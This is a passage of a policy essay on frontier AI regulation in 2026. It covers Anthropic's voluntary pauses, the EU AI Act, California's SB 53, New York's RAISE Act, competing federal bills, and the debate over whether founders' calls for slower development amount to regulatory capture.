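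*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees still at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that it has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later models, and that it recently postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and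 alignment. Anthropic is therefore pausing, at least briefly, even though it dropped its promise to do so. But other developers and the public can't rely on future pauses, because Anthropic is free to skip them.

### What Europe, California and New York made compulsory

By then, legislators had written parts of the first labs' practices into law. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish a framework, even as enthusiasm for regulation has cooled elsewhere.

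In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than those that followed. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and bills in California, New York and Michigan all required large developers to publish safety protocols. California's became SB 53 and New York's became the RAISE Act.

| Rules | Practices made compulsory | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
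|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Testing for severe risks, reducing them, protecting weights, reporting serious incidents | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU; the safety duties normally start above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing and following a framework, reporting on new models, reporting critical incidents | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty also requires revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
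| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 |

The European code is voluntary, but signing and following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it is meeting its legal duties under the Act. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The requirements have become standard enough that in November 2025 METR published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the European code and partly from SB 53.

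Computing thresholds decide which entrants these laws reach. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a language model at six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

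about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Newer models generally use more computing, so some of DeepSeek's successors may well be covered. But V3 was close to the frontier when it came out, which shows how an efficient developer can build a very capable model and remain below the line.

California's revenue test leaves out more entrants. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both state laws use revenue to define a "large frontier developer". Meta and Alibaba easily earn enough to qualify. A start-up that gives away its model's weights might not, and would then escape the full duties however dangerous the model is. Those duties fall on the firms that, by the cost-and-share argument, already had the most reason to behave well.

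For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Suppose a safety problem would delay a release by a month and cost that company $500 million, or 1 percent of its annual revenue. A $1 million fine would not change its decision about whether to delay, though bad publicity and the cost of a court case might. The European fine could change that decision if regulators were willing to impose it.

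SB 53 also lets companies write most of the standard it enforces. A large developer must follow its published framework, but it can change the text if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A firm whose framework already includes an exception for rivals' conduct can use the exception without breaking the law. Companies even have some incentive to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to violate. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the February change didn't put it in breach of California's law. The law does require a large developer to keep a framework and disclose any changes to it.

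### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislators first proposed new national duties for the industry in exchange for fewer state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, according to ArcaMax. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because it would override so many state laws.

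The sponsors narrowed that part in the FRONTIER Act, which they announced in July (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would have displaced new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI, as Policy Gradients describes.

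By December the bargain had largely disappeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Officials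 could limit how quickly capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let officials ban fully automated AI research.

These proposals go well beyond what the founders promised voluntarily, and companies could not rewrite a government standard the way they can rewrite their own frameworks. But the SAFE AI Act's main measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues point out is a very long wait in AI. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

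For now, the federal government relies mostly on promises. The labs signed a White House accord on 29 September, agreeing to police themselves. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. External audits would reduce the reliance on self-assessment, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that they do little unless somebody acts on the results.

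In October *Politico* published Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which the company had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

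Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language, left out some of what it wanted, and came too early for new ideas such as slowing development. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was a bad sign even as an opening offer. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

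### Are the founders seeking protection?

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for much stricter rules. The November essay proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one, and a limit on the industry's overall pace. It would also let the government block releases and internal use. He argues that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however careful the rest are.

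Other founders said similar things within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. He argues that the costs are fixed, so big labs with a single family of models can absorb them, but that they would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

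Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If audits, evaluators and paperwork cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 0.04 percent of a company's revenue at $50 billion, 4 percent at $500 million and 40 percent at $50 million. The burden on smaller firms therefore depends heavily on where Congress sets the revenue threshold. The state laws apply their heaviest duties only to firms above $500 million. The June draft in Congress set a threshold of only $50 million for its wider category of frontier developers, which would have covered much smaller firms for some purposes.

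The argument about custom models is weaker against existing laws. SB 53 covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, not businesses that adapt somebody else's model. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so reaching that threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Few start-ups spend that much on a training run, but more will reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise it. Exempting small models also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

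It is harder to say whom a slower pace would help. A waiting period would hurt the company with the best model most, since it has the most to gain from using that model in research. Trailing developers would catch up if they did not have to wait, but an equal wait for everyone would tend to preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top. Amodei would also pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. There are security reasons for all of these measures, but they would also hold back the developers of the cheap open-weight models that American businesses have been choosing over Anthropic's.

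The leaked draft supports suspicion of Anthropic's motives, because it would have reduced the burden on Anthropic itself. That is a more ordinary kind of self-interest than the attempt to keep out start-ups that Sacks describes. A company trying to keep out start-ups would want expensive licences and a powerful regulator, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators work without a licence and required the government to go to court.

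In September, when Amodei first called for a slower pace, Sacks had made a different objection, that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as exposing the labs. Sacks also told CBS News that fears of AI were turning into a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow down a little by itself. It voluntarily waits 14 days, but VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for everyone. Presumably, Anthropic either doesn't believe the longer wait is necessary for safety or can't sustain it alone.

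Amodei answers that competition can also spread good practice. New recruits often choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. This could explain why frameworks spread among firms competing for the same researchers, but it rests on Amodei's own account. A developer would also feel little of this pressure if it hires from another pool of talent or its recruits don't ask about safety. Amodei concedes that leading the field, which gives Anthropic this influence, also speeds the field up.

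Founders have asked for laws to bind their competitors before, as the DNA synthesis firms did, and such laws can benefit everyone else as well as their sponsors. The call to slow down has support from employees as well as chief executives. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some of them presumably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed. They asked for an international effort because an American law alone would leave the same problem between countries that now exists between companies.
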